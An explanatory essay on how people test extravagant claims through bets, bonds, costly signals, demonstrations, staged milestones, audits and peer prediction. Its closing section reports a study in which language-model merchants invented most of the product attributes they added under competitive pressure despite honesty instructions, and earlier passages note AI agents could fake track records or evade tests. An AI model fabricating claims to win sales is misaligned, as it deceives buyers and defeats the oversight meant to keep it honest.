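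None of the five-year bets from 2023 had reached its deadline by December 2026. One for $100,000 runs until June 14, 2028, and Yudkowsky's runs until about a month later. If the evidence is ambiguous by then, some of the people deciding the outcome will owe money. *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky* describes a bet in which Caplan has a similar conflict of interest. Karnofsky wins $5,000 if AI transforms the world economy by the end of 2044, and Caplan decides whether it plausibly has. Outside judges can be corrupt too, as people who manipulate how prediction markets resolve have found. Some claims also leave a judge with nothing to evaluate.

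### When willingness to bet doesn't reveal belief

The economist Noah Smith showed how easily a bettor can hide an opinion. In *Bets do not (necessarily) reveal beliefs* (2013), he described taking odds of 50 to 1 on an event from the economist Brad DeLong and giving Patrick Chovanec odds of 25 to 1 on the same event. With a dollar bet at each set of odds, Smith would win $25 overall if the event happened and break even if it didn't. Both opponents thought he was foolish, and neither could tell what he believed.

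A fraud could cancel a stake by secretly betting with someone else that their own claim is false. Tabarrok argues in *Bets and Beliefs* (Marginal Revolution, 2013) that most personal bets are too unusual for this. For example, he once bet Caplan on how a particular expert would answer a question, an outcome no one sells insurance against. An acceptor should be more careful with claims about share prices or elections, because a claimant can easily offset the stake with another bet.

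Some hedges are emotional. In a discussion of Smith's post *Bets do not necessarily reveal beliefs*, a commenter recalled that Stephen Hawking bet against the existence of black holes. If they existed, he would be too proud of his work to mind losing, and if they didn't, winning would be some consolation for the wasted years.

Publicity can also be worth more than the stake. Colbourn has a separate €10,000 bet that AI will kill everyone by the end of 2027, described in *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*. He said he wanted to show how serious he was, and that a smaller sum wouldn't have the same impact. If publicity is worth *B* to a claimant, they will accept the bet when

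*t* ≥ (*X* − *B*)/(*X* + *Y*).

If the battery inventor values the attention at $50, he will risk $99 to win $1 even if he is only 49% sure he will win. Multiplying both sides of the bet by 100 would raise the confidence he needs to 98.5%, but he would then have to risk $9,900.

Few people can afford that, and those who can may not want to. An inventor with only $100, who treats every halving of his wealth as equally bad, would have to be 99.8% sure to risk $99 to win $1. With $1,000, he would have to be about 99.05% sure. Yudkowsky said $150,000 was the most he wanted to stake, given his wealth. Another sceptic thought the right odds on UFOs were at least 1,000 to 1, but offered only 50 to 1 because he didn't think people should bet more than they are willing to lose.

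Small bets may not reveal much about what a person believes. The economist Tyler Cowen compares them to cheering for a sports team, and would learn more from how people spend their money and time. Caplan replies in *Bets, Portfolios, and Belief Revelation*, on Bet On It, that people tend to treat each bet separately, so even small ones are informative. Both can be right about different people. Someone accepting a small bet has less reason to worry that it is only cheering if the claimant had nothing to gain from an audience.

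### Why a willing opponent is a warning

Before accepting a bet, people should consider why the claimant is offering it. Suppose an inventor offers someone an even bet of $100 that a battery will last a year, and they think the chance is 40%. By betting against the battery, they would seem to gain $20 on average. But the inventor has tested it. If 90% of inventors whose batteries will last a year would offer this bet, and only 10% of other inventors would, the offer raises the chance from 40% to about 86%. Someone who accepted would then lose about $71 on average.

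The no-trade argument in economics is a general version of this. If two people start from the same beliefs and differ only in what they have learned since, and each knows the other is rational, they shouldn't bet with each other just to make money. Each should take the other's willingness to bet as a sign that the other knows something they don't. People who do bet usually disagree about what the evidence means, as Wallace and Hampden did, or think too highly of their own judgement.

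A claimant who expects everybody to refuse can offer to bet any amount, so the offer alone doesn't show that the claimant is sincere. *The Convexity of Water Painfully Demonstrated*, Scientific Opinion's April 1870 report of Hampden's defeat, suggested that he might have thought his challenge would look like strong proof of his opinion with little risk of losing the money.

The acceptor can get around this by treating *Y* as a fee for information. If the inventor offers to risk $99 against $1, the acceptor can lose at most $1, which is a reasonable price for finding out whether the inventor will hand over the $99.

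## Costly signals and demonstrations that need no judge

Someone has to decide who won a bet, and Wallace's years of trouble with Hampden show how badly that can go. A costly signal needs no ruling because the acceptor watches what the claimant does before the deal and asks whether a fraud would have done the same.

### Spence's job applicants

An employer can see how much education an applicant has but not how productive the applicant will be. In *Job Market Signaling* (1973), the economist Michael Spence used a small example to show how employers could use education to tell good workers from bad ones, even if it taught the workers nothing.

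The example has two groups of workers, one worth 1 to the employer and the other worth 2. Each unit of education costs the less productive workers 1 and the more productive ones ½, counting time and effort as well as fees. Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least a certain level of education, and 1 to everyone else. Education short of that level or beyond it doesn't raise a worker's pay, so each worker gets either exactly the required amount or none. A worker who gets none ends up with 1.

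| Education required | Less productive worker's pay minus cost of studying | More productive worker's pay minus cost of studying | Who studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.6 | everyone |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.25 | only the more productive |
| 2.4 | −0.4 | 0.8 | nobody |

Any requirement between 1 and 2 separates the groups. The employer then finds that educated workers are worth 2, so it has no reason to change the pay scale. If the requirement were 0.8, the employer would soon notice that many educated workers were worth only 1.

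This information can be expensive. If 80% of workers were in the more productive group and nobody could signal, the employer would pay everyone the average of 1.8. With a requirement of 1.5, the more productive workers end up with 1.25 and the others with 1, so both groups are worse off.

Spence's critical assumption is that the signal costs productive workers less. If it cost everyone the same, everyone would make the same choice and the employer would learn nothing. More generally, the signal must cost less, or bring more, to those whose claim is true. Economists call this the single-crossing condition, because it makes the two groups' indifference curves (the combinations of signal and reward that each finds equally good) cross only once. *Undermining Mental Proof* (2024) explains that the condition is needed because an act shows only that the person expected its benefits to exceed its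 costs, so it can't prove anything unless someone faking it would lose by it.

For an offer, suppose the signal costs an honest claimant *x* and a fraud *z*. Being believed is worth *c* − *k* to the honest claimant, who has to deliver, and *c* to the fraud, who doesn't. The signal therefore works if *x* is at most *c* − *k* and *z* is more than *c*, which is possible only if

*x*/*z* < (*c* − *k*)/*c*.

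Stakes must meet the same condition. At a price of $100 and a delivery cost of $40, a signal must cost an honest claimant less than 60 cents for every dollar it costs a fraud. With a bond, the arbiter creates this difference by taking more money from frauds, but without an arbiter, something else must make the signal more expensive for them.

### The handicap principle

In 1975 the biologist Amotz Zahavi suggested a similar theory about animals, in which a peacock's tail attracts mates because it is a handicap. Only a healthy male can survive with one, so the tail is reliable evidence of his quality. Many biologists doubted this until 1990, when Alan Grafen published a model in which honest displays evolve because a larger display reduces a weak male's chance of survival more than a strong male's. Zahavi's idea, known as the handicap principle, then became the leading explanation of honest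 signals in biology.

Penn and Számadó (2019), in *The Handicap Principle*, argue that biologists misread Grafen's model. Zahavi thought waste itself kept signals honest. In Grafen's model, males invest only as much in display as is worthwhile given their condition, and selection favours those that do so efficiently. Számadó, Zachar and colleagues (2023), in *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs*, present a mathematical model with stable outcomes in which signalling costs honest animals nothing or even benefits them. Számadó, Samu and Takács (2022), in *Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling*, argue that the potential cost of cheating keeps signallers honest.

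The critics seem right about the logic, as a bond illustrates. An honest claimant usually gets the whole bond back, so the signal costs them little. The acceptor believes it because a fraud would lose the bond.

### Burning money

A claimant might try to prove good faith by burning money in front of the acceptor. This is about the worst signal available, because burning a dollar costs honest and dishonest claimants the same amount. The table uses the same $100 price and $40 delivery cost, and assumes that the acceptor pays after seeing the money burned.

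| Amount burned | Honest claimant's profit | Fraud's profit |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $60 | $100 |
| $50 | $10 | $50 |
| $80 | −$20 | $20 |
| $100 | −$40 | $0 |

As the amount a claimant must burn rises, honest claimants drop out first. They lose money by taking part once it exceeds $60, while frauds still profit until it reaches $100. If the payment is all they want, someone who burns $80 to win $100 is therefore probably a fraud.

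Some honest claimants want more than the payment. Suppose an inventor is offered $100 for a battery that costs him $40 to deliver, and he values seeing people use it at $70. The deal is worth $130 to him and $100 to a fraud who delivers nothing, so he could set himself apart by burning $110. But he would also gain by giving the battery away, since he values delivery at more than it costs him. The acceptor should ask him to do that instead of burning money.

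Bostrom's mugger could burn 1,000 livres to get Pascal's 10. A fraud would lose 990 by doing this, but a being who can create any amount of money would lose nothing, so the signal would be cheaper for the genuine claimant, as Spence requires. Pascal would then have some reason to think that the mugger had an unusual supply of money. He would know much less about whether the mugger could supply happy days, since a signal of one ability needn't be a signal of another.

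The signal also works only if Pascal is the only person watching. If 1,000 people each have $100 to hand over, a fraud can burn $50,000 in public and still collect twice that. A claimant in public has to burn more than he could collect from the whole audience, and no single acceptor knows how much that is.

### Why repeat customers change the answer

A company that pays a film star to hold a bottle of shampoo comes close to burning money. *Dissipative Advertising Signals Quality even without Repeat Purchases* (Linnemer, 2008) sets out the usual explanation, which comes from the economist Phillip Nelson. The advertisement gives almost no information about the shampoo and costs more than the company could recover from first-time buyers, so only a company that expects those buyers to come back can afford it.

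Suppose a satisfied customer buys five times at $100 and a cheated customer buys once. Each sale costs the honest seller $40 to supply, so the honest seller makes $300 from each customer and the fraud makes $100. Spending between $100 and $300 per customer on advertising now separates them. In general, an honest seller can outspend a fraud if the number of purchases, *n*, satisfies

*n*(*c* − *k*) > *c*.

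Two purchases are enough if delivery costs $40, but it would take 11 if delivery cost $90. These figures don't account for later sales being worth less because of the wait.

A seller can send the same signal with a low introductory price. If the first item is free, a fraud earns nothing from it. An honest seller loses $40 on that item and makes $240 on the next four, for a total of $200, the same as if they had burned $100. But the customer is $100 better off, so giving the item away looks like the better signal.

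But a giveaway also attracts extra customers, and supplying them may cost a good seller more than a bad one. Linnemer reports that in a model by Paul Milgrom and John Roberts, a low price is enough to signal quality if good products are cheaper to make than bad ones. If good products cost more to make, adding some advertising can help.

In Linnemer's own model, advertising helps signal quality even when nobody buys twice. Sellers differ in both quality and costs. A high price deters imitators with low costs, who lose more by selling less, and a low price deters those with high costs. A good seller can't deter both with one price, so it has to advertise as well. It still earns no more than the worst seller with the same costs, because signalling uses up everything it would have gained from better quality. Evidence from real markets is mixed, though Linnemer cites later studies of cars and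 prescription drugs that fit the theory better.

Nelson's argument depends on customers learning from the first purchase. With some medical treatments and car repairs, they may never find out whether the work was good, in which case a cheated customer is as likely to return as a satisfied one. The argument also requires a second purchase, and someone who has received 1,000 quadrillion happy days doesn't need to return to the mugger.

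### Messages that cost almost nothing

Even a tiny difference in costs can convey some information. *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* (Gyarmathy and Lukyanov, 2025) models meetings between members of two groups, who each choose peace or conflict. Normal people prefer peace if they expect the other side to be peaceful, while bad people always attack. One person in each meeting can send a message before they choose.

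If messages are free, they carry no information. A normal sender wants the other person not to attack. A bad sender wants the same, because he gains most by attacking someone peaceful, so both would send whichever message worked better. The cheap talk of Pascal's mugger has the same problem.

Gyarmathy and Lukyanov then suppose that sending a peaceful message brings the sender a small loss. The loss is smallest for normal people whose past experience of the other group is reassuring, larger for normal people whose experience is alarming, and at least as large for bad people. A warlord, for example, might lose a little support among his own fighters by talking of peace. The message becomes informative if only the reassured normal people find it worth sending.

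However, a small difference in cost can support only a small reward. Suppose a message costs an honest claimant one cent and a fraud two cents. It meets the 60-cent condition, but nobody would give up a $100 fraud to save two cents. The acceptor could deter frauds by accepting only one such offer in 5,500, chosen at random. An honest claimant would then spend one cent to earn about 1.1 cents on average, while a fraud would spend two cents to earn about 1.8, so only honest claimants would send the message and the acceptor would turn nearly all of them away.

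### When faking gets cheaper

Signals can stop working when technology makes them easier to fake. Workers on Freelancer.com apply for jobs with a short written proposal and a price. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) measured how closely proposals for coding jobs matched the job descriptions. Before language models became common, tailoring a proposal one standard deviation better raised a worker's chance of being hired as much as cutting the price by $26. Tailoring took effort, and workers who made that effort were more likely to finish the job.

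After language models spread, employers gave tailoring much less attention, and it no longer predicted whether a worker would finish the job. To isolate the effect of losing the signal, Galdin and Silbert simulated the earlier market without it. In the simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often.

*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) studied the same website's introduction of an AI tool for writing cover letters. The correlation between tailoring and callbacks fell by 52%, and employers relied more on work histories. Work histories may be a poor substitute, because Galdin and Silbert estimate that the characteristics employers could already see, including reputation on the site, explained only about 3% of the differences in ability that proposals had revealed.

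An inventor's detailed technical plan used to be some evidence that he had thought about his invention, but a fraud can now use AI to produce one in minutes. Honest people may also have to work harder to stand out. *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (Vaccari, 2026) presents a model in which easier imitation can force able job applicants to produce so much more that the extra effort outweighs what AI saves, even though employers still learn exactly who is able. Applicants in the model can also offer evidence that AI can't easily replace, such as a supervised work trial.

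Frauds have a reason to copy any signal that works. In *The Co-evolution of Costly Signaling and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (2026), a costly signal spreads because it wins cooperation, then attracts exploiters and loses its effect. Someone who always trusts the same signal when accepting offers should expect it to become less reliable in a similar way.

### Demonstrations of ability

A work trial is hard to fake because someone without the skill can't do the work, however much they spend. Claimants can offer several demonstrations like this, and the acceptor can often judge the result without a third party.

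Some problems are hard to solve but easy to check. If someone claims to have a fast way to factor large numbers, the acceptor can secretly choose two 300-digit primes, multiply them and ask for the factors. The acceptor already knows the answer, so no judge is needed to check the reply.

A company that holds cryptocurrency for its customers can offer a proof of reserves. It uses the secret keys to its accounts to sign a message that someone else chose, and anyone can check the signatures and add up the balances. The casino in St. Petersburg did much the same when it showed Pascal its stacks of cash.

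A claimant can also provide a small sample of what it promises. If the mugger says he can grant 1,000 quadrillion happy days, Pascal might first ask for one free happy day, or for a gold coin conjured out of thin air.

How much Pascal should learn from the coin depends on how easily a fraud could fake it. Suppose one fraud in 1,000 is a good enough conjurer, and a genuine Operator would certainly succeed. Seeing the coin then multiplies the odds that the mugger has the powers he claims by 1,000, from one in a quadrillion to about one in a trillion. Reaching even odds would take a trick that only one fraud in a quadrillion could manage. An agent with unbounded utility was already willing to pay, so the coin only makes it willing to pay for a smaller promise.

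### Why ability isn't enough

Even a perfect demonstration would not show Pascal that the mugger was sincere. He gave a genuine Operator only a 10% chance of keeping his word, and a gold coin would not change that. The person who factors the number can still take the fee and do no further work. A company with proven reserves may owe more than it holds, may have borrowed the coins for the day, and can move them an hour later.

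Demonstrations work best together with a stake. In the $100 example with a good arbiter, proving ability first cuts the stake needed from about $120 to about $52, though fully compensating the acceptor still requires a larger stake. Locking the reserves in escrow would also protect customers better than displaying them, because the company couldn't spend them before the customers were paid.

A sample that includes some actual delivery doesn't prove good intentions, because a fraud can afford to keep a small promise if it leads to a larger payment. Someone who takes $10 and returns $20 has spent $10 to make the victim more willing to hand over $1,000. Ponzi schemes work this way, paying early investors with later investors' money. Repeat business separates honest sellers from frauds who cheat on the first sale, but it doesn't stop a fraud who is willing to wait for a bigger sale. The acceptor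 should compare what the sample cost the claimant with what the claimant stands to gain next.

### Staged and selected samples

A claimant who chooses the test can make it easy. The factoring expert could multiply two primes at home, bring the product and "discover" the factors in front of an audience. The mugger could hide the coin in his sleeve beforehand. Someone claiming to be a brilliant mathematician could bring a proof written by someone else or by an AI model. The acceptor should therefore choose the problem, preferably at the last moment, and control the equipment.

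Selection is harder to spot because every part of the sample may be real. Suppose a fraudster opens 1,024 anonymous accounts to post weekly predictions about a share price. Each week he predicts a rise from half of the remaining accounts and a fall from the other half, then deletes the accounts that were wrong. After ten weeks, one account is left, with ten correct predictions in a row.

A person guessing ten yes-or-no outcomes has one chance in 1,024 of getting them all right, but a fraud who uses 1,024 accounts to post every possible sequence of guesses is certain to have one account with a perfect record. That record is therefore no evidence of skill. If the acceptor picks that account and asks for ten more predictions, the fraud has to guess like anyone else. An AI agent that can open accounts at almost no cost could produce longer records in the same way, so the acceptor should count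 only predictions made after choosing which account to watch.

The size of the sample also matters. A chemist who makes one gram of a drug may not be able to make a tonne, and an investor who doubles $100 may fail to double $1 billion. A sample is most useful when the promise consists of many things like it. If the promise is one enormous thing, the acceptor may never see a representative part.

### Why some frauds choose implausible claims

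All this assumes that a fraud wants to look genuine to as many people as possible. The security researcher Cormac Herley argues in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* (2012) that some frauds do better by looking ridiculous. Of the scam emails collected on one website, 51% mentioned Nigeria as the source of the money and another 34% mentioned other West African countries. Many people already associated Nigeria with this kind of scam, so it seems an odd choice for a scammer who could have named any country.

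Sending the email costs almost nothing, but the fraud then has to spend hours writing to everyone who answers. Most of them will work out what is going on before they pay. Herley calls people who would eventually pay "viable" targets. If a viable target brings a net gain of *G* and each failed attempt costs *C*, pursuing everyone who replies is profitable only if the viable share is more than

*C*/(*G* + *C*).

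If 1% of the people who reply are viable, each success has to bring in 99 times the cost of a failure to break even.

Suppose each victim pays $2,000 and each reply takes $25 worth of work.

| Email | Replies | Victims who pay | Fraud's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | 1,000 | 10 | −$5,000 |
| Far-fetched | 50 | 5 | $8,750 |

The far-fetched email finds half as many victims but avoids 945 people who would have wasted the scammer's time. In effect, the scammer makes the victims send the signal, since anyone who answers such an email has shown unusual trust. Herley infers this from the economics and the wording of the emails, without evidence of what scammers were thinking. Scammers needn't have planned this, because those who kept using whatever made money would end up with similar emails.

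On this account, someone who asks for a stake is one of the people the email was meant to put off. A fraudster who recognises this should stop writing, so asking is an easy way to end the conversation. People can also fight back by pretending to be interested. In the example, 350 fake replies would cost the fraudster $8,750 and wipe out the profit.

But Herley's argument depends on replies being expensive to handle. If an AI model could handle each one for ten cents and fool the same people, the plausible email would earn $19,900 and the far-fetched one $9,995. Scammers would then have good reason to switch to the plausible email.

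## Claims that nobody can check

Many extravagant promises cannot be demonstrated before payment or checked afterwards. A bond does not help in these cases, because a fraud whose claim nobody can prove false gets the stake back as easily as an honest claimant does.

### Four kinds of unverifiable claim

Claims are hard to check for different reasons, and each reason affects the detection probability *q* differently.

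| Why it is hard to check | Example of an offer | Effect on *q* | What can still help |
|---|---|---|---|
| The outcome is far off | a pill that will let a 40-year-old live to 120 | zero for decades, then lower each year as people and records disappear | a stake that earns interest; payment in steps |
| Only the two parties saw what happened | an investor will explain in private how he made his fortune | low, because the arbiter hears two conflicting stories | small payments; repeat business; fines for lying |
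| It is a matter of judgement | a novel as good as *War and Peace* | depends on the judges, who may also condemn good work | a refund on request; several judges, with some checks on them |
| Nobody will ever observe it | happy lives for people in another world | no higher than the chance of condemning a true claim | nothing that depends on a verdict |

*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2024) reviews more than 25 ways to reward people for honest reports that nobody can verify. It classifies these problems by who can see the truth and when, and includes a case missing from the table, in which the truth makes the reward worthless. If a manager asks an employee how likely the firm is to go bankrupt next quarter and promises to pay for an accurate answer afterwards, the employee should say there is no chance, because a bankrupt firm won't pay. Caplan avoided this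 problem in his bet on the end of the world by paying Yudkowsky in advance.

### What delay does to a stake

Suppose the pill costs $100 and its seller posts a $125 stake, which would cover the buyer's loss on average if the arbiter caught 80% of false claims and ruled at once. If the stake earns nothing while it is held and the seller could make 5% a year elsewhere, losing it in 30 years is like losing about $29 today, and losing it in 50 years is like losing about $11 today.

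The seller also goes without the money during the wait, but that costs an honest seller as much as it costs a fraud. A longer wait increases this cost for everyone while reducing the extra cost to frauds.

To see when this becomes fatal, let *d* be today's value of a dollar returned on the day of the ruling. Posting a stake *S* costs a fraud *S*[1 − (1 − *q*)*d*] and an honest claimant *S*[1 − (1 − *e*)*d*]. The table uses the usual $40 delivery cost, an 80% chance of catching a false claim and a 2% chance of condemning a true one.

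| Years until the ruling | Stake needed to deter frauds | Most an honest seller would stake |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $124 | $900 |
| 10 | $114 | $151 |
| 15 | $111 | $114 |
| 20 | $108 | $95 |
| 30 | $105 | $78 |

After about 16 years, no stake can deter frauds without also driving away honest sellers. For a buyer who wants full compensation, the limit is about eight years, because the forfeited money also arrives late.

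Paying interest on the stake solves this problem. If the stake earns the same 5% and the loser forfeits the interest too, any stake from just over $125 to $3,000 works, however long the wait. After 30 years, $125 will have grown to $540. If the account pays only 3%, the limit rises from 16 years to about 40. But the interest has to stay in the account. If the seller collects it every year, the stake has to be $540 from the start for a fraudulent seller to face the same loss.

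Someone still has to collect the money decades later. If there is a 2% chance each year that the custodian fails or the records disappear, a *q* of 80% falls to about 44% after 30 years, and the buyer needs a stake of $229. With the pill, the buyer will be dead by the time the claim proves false, so the terms should name an heir who can collect.

The parties could settle earlier by using a forecast in place of the outcome. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) proposes a market in which people make forecasts one after another, and the market may close at random after each one. It pays all but a few forecasters based on how close they came to the final forecast. That forecast can stand in for the truth because the last forecaster has access to more information than the earlier ones.

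A bond settled this way would punish claimants for disagreeing with the experts. If a panel of geologists had ruled on Wegener's theory of continental drift in 1930, he would probably have lost his bond. Early settlement shortens the wait, but it can raise *e* for surprising claims that turn out to be true.

### Facts that both sides know but cannot prove

After an hour alone together, the acceptor and the investor both know whether the investor explained his method or talked about something else. If they disagree, neither can prove to an arbiter what was said.

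Sanford Grossman, Oliver Hart and John Moore built much of the theory of incomplete contracts on facts of this kind, which economists call "observable but not verifiable". A contract can't usefully make payment depend on a fact that no court can establish. The parties can agree in advance on how to revise the terms, but *Incomplete Contracts and Renegotiation* (Hart and Moore, 1988) shows that such agreements have severe limits, because the parties can always cancel the contract and bargain again.

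Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole replied that if both sides know the truth, a well-designed system of fines can reveal it. In the version Fehr, Powell and Wilkening (2014) describe in *Handing Out Guns at a Knife Fight*, a buyer has to announce what a good is worth to him, and the announcement sets the price. Suppose he says 100. The seller can challenge him, and the buyer then immediately pays a fine and is offered the good for 105. If it is really worth 200 to him, he gains 95 by accepting, but if it is worth 100, he would lose 5. Accepting therefore exposes the lie, and the seller gets a reward. If the buyer refuses, the seller also pays a fine and there is no sale. A seller who knows the true value should challenge only lies, so the buyer should tell the truth.

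When Fehr and colleagues tried this in a laboratory, buyers often understated the value slightly and sellers often didn't challenge them. When sellers did, buyers refused 80% of the new offers. After a small lie, refusing cost the buyer money but also punished the seller who had got them fined. Most pairs opted out of the system when they could. Smaller fines didn't help much, since buyers still refused 65% of the offers that followed small lies and only 36% of pairs kept the system. Aghion, Fehr and colleagues (2015), in *The Role of Bounded Rationality and Imperfect Information in Subgame Perfect Implementation*, found that a similar mechanism by Moore and Rafael Repullo also often failed, even when both sides knew the value exactly.

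Later designs did better. Fehr, Powell and Wilkening (2021), in *Behavioral Constraints on the Design of Subgame-Perfect Implementation Mechanisms*, accounted for people's desire to retaliate and achieved high rates of truth-telling. Chen, Holden and colleagues (2023), in *Getting dynamic implementation to work*, used a system of simultaneous reports that also worked well and that people chose to use. So there are ways to deal with this kind of unverifiability. But to use such a system for the investor's lesson, the parties would need an equivalent of the 105 offer, something the acceptor would buy only if he were lying about what he had learned. It may be easier to pay the investor in small amounts and stop if he strays from the lesson.

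### Paying in steps

When the outcome is far off, the acceptor can put the price in escrow and release it as the claimant reaches milestones. Suppose an inventor wants $100 towards a flying car. The two sides agree on four milestones (drawings, an engine, a scale model and a flight), each costing an honest inventor $10.

If each milestone pays $25, a fraud who can fake the drawings and the engine for $5 each will collect $50 and leave with a $40 profit. If the payments are $5, $5, $20 and $70, the fraud makes nothing from the first two and can't reach the others. But the honest inventor now has to put up as much as $20 of her own money before the larger payments arrive, compared with $10 under equal payments. To be safe, the total paid out by any stage should not exceed the cost of faking everything up to that stage.

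A claimant who writes the test or supplies the evidence can make a milestone easy to fake. *When the Consumer Is an Agent* (2026) proposes contracts for individual tasks done by AI agents, such as copying a file to another site. Before the agent starts, an operator sets a deadline and a test that a program can run on the result. The evidence has to come from a source other than the agent, because a service can accept a request and appear to be working even though nothing has changed at the other end. The agent never sees the test results. The contracts are designed to catch honest mistakes, though, and the paper doesn't cover agents that try to evade the test.

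Milestones are also weak evidence for a final result that doesn't depend on them. The seller's pill could pass every blood test for ten years and still do nothing for people over 90. If 90% of pills that work and 60% of useless ones would pass, passing multiplies the odds that the pill works by only 1.5.

### Random audits

Some claims can be checked, but checking every one would be too expensive. If ten scientists each stake money on a result and there is only enough money to repeat one study, the organiser can choose which study to repeat after all ten have committed.

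Vaccari (2026), in *Market tallies*, gives a condition for audits to keep people honest. Let β be the chance that an audit exposes a false claim, *F* the penalty for an exposed claimant, and *G* the most that a claimant can gain from a false claim that goes unnoticed. Lying doesn't pay if

β*F* ≥ (1 − β)*G*.

The left side is the average penalty and the right side is the average gain. Suppose an auditor examines a tenth of claims and recognises 80% of the false ones among them, so β is 8%. If a successful lie is worth $100, the penalty has to be at least $1,150. As with escrow, this assumes that an exposed claimant gains nothing from the deal. If exposed claimants keep the $100, the penalty has to be at least $1,250, as in the earlier example with a *q* of 8%.

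The main weakness of audits is that they only work when the auditor can find out the truth. An auditor can visit the pill factory and confirm that it uses the advertised ingredients, but can't find out this year, on any budget, whether today's customers will live to 120.

### Judges and independent reports

The simplest arrangement for a matter of judgement, such as the promised novel, is to let the reader ask for a refund, as with the attention bond. The writer then has to trust the reader, so a writer with a lot at stake will want someone else to decide.

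Even weak judges can be useful if there are several of them. Suppose a judge condemns 60% of bad novels and 40% of good ones. At a price of $100 and a writing cost of $40, no stake works, because deterring a fraud takes more than $167 and an honest writer wouldn't risk more than $150 (ignoring holding costs). A majority vote of three such judges condemns 64.8% of bad novels and 35.2% of good ones, so any stake between about $155 and $170 then works.

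This assumes that the judges read the book and form their opinions independently. A flat fee gives them no reason to do either. Economists have therefore looked for ways to reward judges based on how their reports compare with each other, an approach called peer prediction.

The basic idea goes back to a 2005 paper by Nolan Miller and colleagues, which proposes paying each person according to how well their report predicts what another person will say. If what one person has seen is informative about what the others have seen, reporting honestly can be that person's best response when the others are honest. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) describes an AI-assisted attempt to design such a scheme to get people to grade honestly. An internal reviewer rejected the scheme because the graders' scores didn't depend on what they had seen, so it couldn't reward them for reporting it.

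Rewarding simple agreement isn't enough. Lehmann gives the example of someone who recognises an Iberian lynx in a picture but expects others to see only a lynx. If the reward depends on matching the others' answer, the expert does better by leaving out "Iberian".

*Securely Trading Unverifiable Information without Trust* (Kong, Ma and Wu, 2019) uses a more careful rule for hospitals that label medical scans as benign or malignant. The rule takes how often two hospitals agree on the same scan and subtracts how often their labels match when each labels a different scan. The table applies the rule to four scans, two of them benign.

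| What the two hospitals do | Agreement on the same scan | Agreement on different scans | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both label every scan correctly | 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Both write "benign" on everything | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| One is right every time; the other misses one malignant scan | 3/4 | 5/12 | 1/3 |
| Both call the two darkest scans malignant | 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

The rule catches hospitals that always give the same answer. But two hospitals that look only at how dark the scans are can score twice as much as two that try to read the scans and disagree once, as the last row shows.

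Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, show that this problem is general. People can nearly always coordinate on some irrelevant feature that takes little effort to observe, such as an essay's length. If the organiser doesn't know in advance how the useful information is distributed, no scheme that relies only on reports can guarantee that honesty earns everyone the highest reward. Vaccari describes an even simpler version, in which several witnesses each get a reward if they all say the same thing. Because the reward "encourages agreement, not accuracy", they may tell the truth or settle on a common falsehood.

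Gao and colleagues recommend occasional checks by someone trustworthy. In a class where students grade each other's essays, a teaching assistant could regrade a few at random. The students who graded those essays earn a reward for agreeing with the assistant, and everyone else gets a fixed amount. Students then gain nothing by coordinating with each other. Surprisingly, this method needs fewer checks than one that combines checks with peer prediction.

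*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) applies peer prediction to language models and considers participants who start with different beliefs. If the pool of participants is large and representative enough, no one gains much by tailoring a lie to a particular person, but the pool can still agree on something false.

Experimental evidence is limited. Lehmann concludes that organisations shouldn't rely on these methods yet, partly because most are so complicated that participants don't understand how to earn the reward. In a promising experiment by Ezra Karger and colleagues with 1,284 participants, those rewarded for accurately predicting the answers of "superforecasters", people with excellent forecasting records, were more accurate than those simply asked for their opinion. But the superforecasters were competing to predict real outcomes, so their answers could be checked against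 what happened, which is impossible with an unverifiable claim.

### Selling information that the buyer can't see first

A claimant who sells information has a further problem, because buyers can't tell whether it is worth the price until they see it, and then they no longer need to buy it. Kong and colleagues' protocol, SMind, tries to solve this for a company that wants two hospitals to label a set of scans.

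The company and both hospitals first put deposits into a program on a blockchain. The company sends each hospital the scans in a different random order, so that the hospitals can't earn a good score with a scheme such as calling every second scan malignant. Each hospital encrypts its answers and sends them to the company, along with a digital commitment that prevents it from changing them later. The hospitals then calculate their payment together using a cryptographic method that hides their answers from each other. Finally, they release the decryption keys so the company can read the answers and object if something is wrong.

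| What goes wrong | What happens to the deposits |
|---|---|
| The hospitals report different payments or don't release their keys in time | the program takes the hospitals' deposits and returns the company's |
| A hospital releases the wrong key | the company gets all the deposits |
| The company proves that the answers are for the wrong scans or the payment is wrong | the company gets all the deposits, minus costs |
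| The company objects without good reason | the hospitals share all the deposits, minus costs |
| Both hospitals give the same wrong diagnosis | nobody loses a deposit |

The deposits secure the exchange, which a program can check, so neither side can run off with the other's money or data. The scheme relies on peer prediction for the truth of the diagnoses, but a buyer who sees large deposits might think they guarantee the answers too.

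SMind also depends on the hospitals not knowing each other's identities while they write their answers, and on nobody making side payments afterwards that an outside judge could enforce. Kong and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't robust. If one hospital behaves irrationally and reports a different payment, both lose their deposits.

### Penalties based on complaints

A marketplace that cannot check individual products may still receive complaints from customers who feel cheated. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether complaints alone are enough to control AI merchants that write their own product listings.

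Researchers gave merchants played by language models some of the true attributes of real products and let them add others to attract buyers. Even when the merchants were told to be honest, 63% to 80% of the attributes they added under competitive pressure were false, depending on the model. Of six wordings of the instruction, only a warning that lying would damage the merchant's reputation helped much, and only with two of the four models, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini-2.5-Flash. Those two still invented 48% and 43% of the attributes they added. All four models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may behave differently.

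The lies also worked on AI buyers. Given a choice between an honest listing and the same listing with one invented feature, even the model fooled least often picked the false listing 80% of the time.

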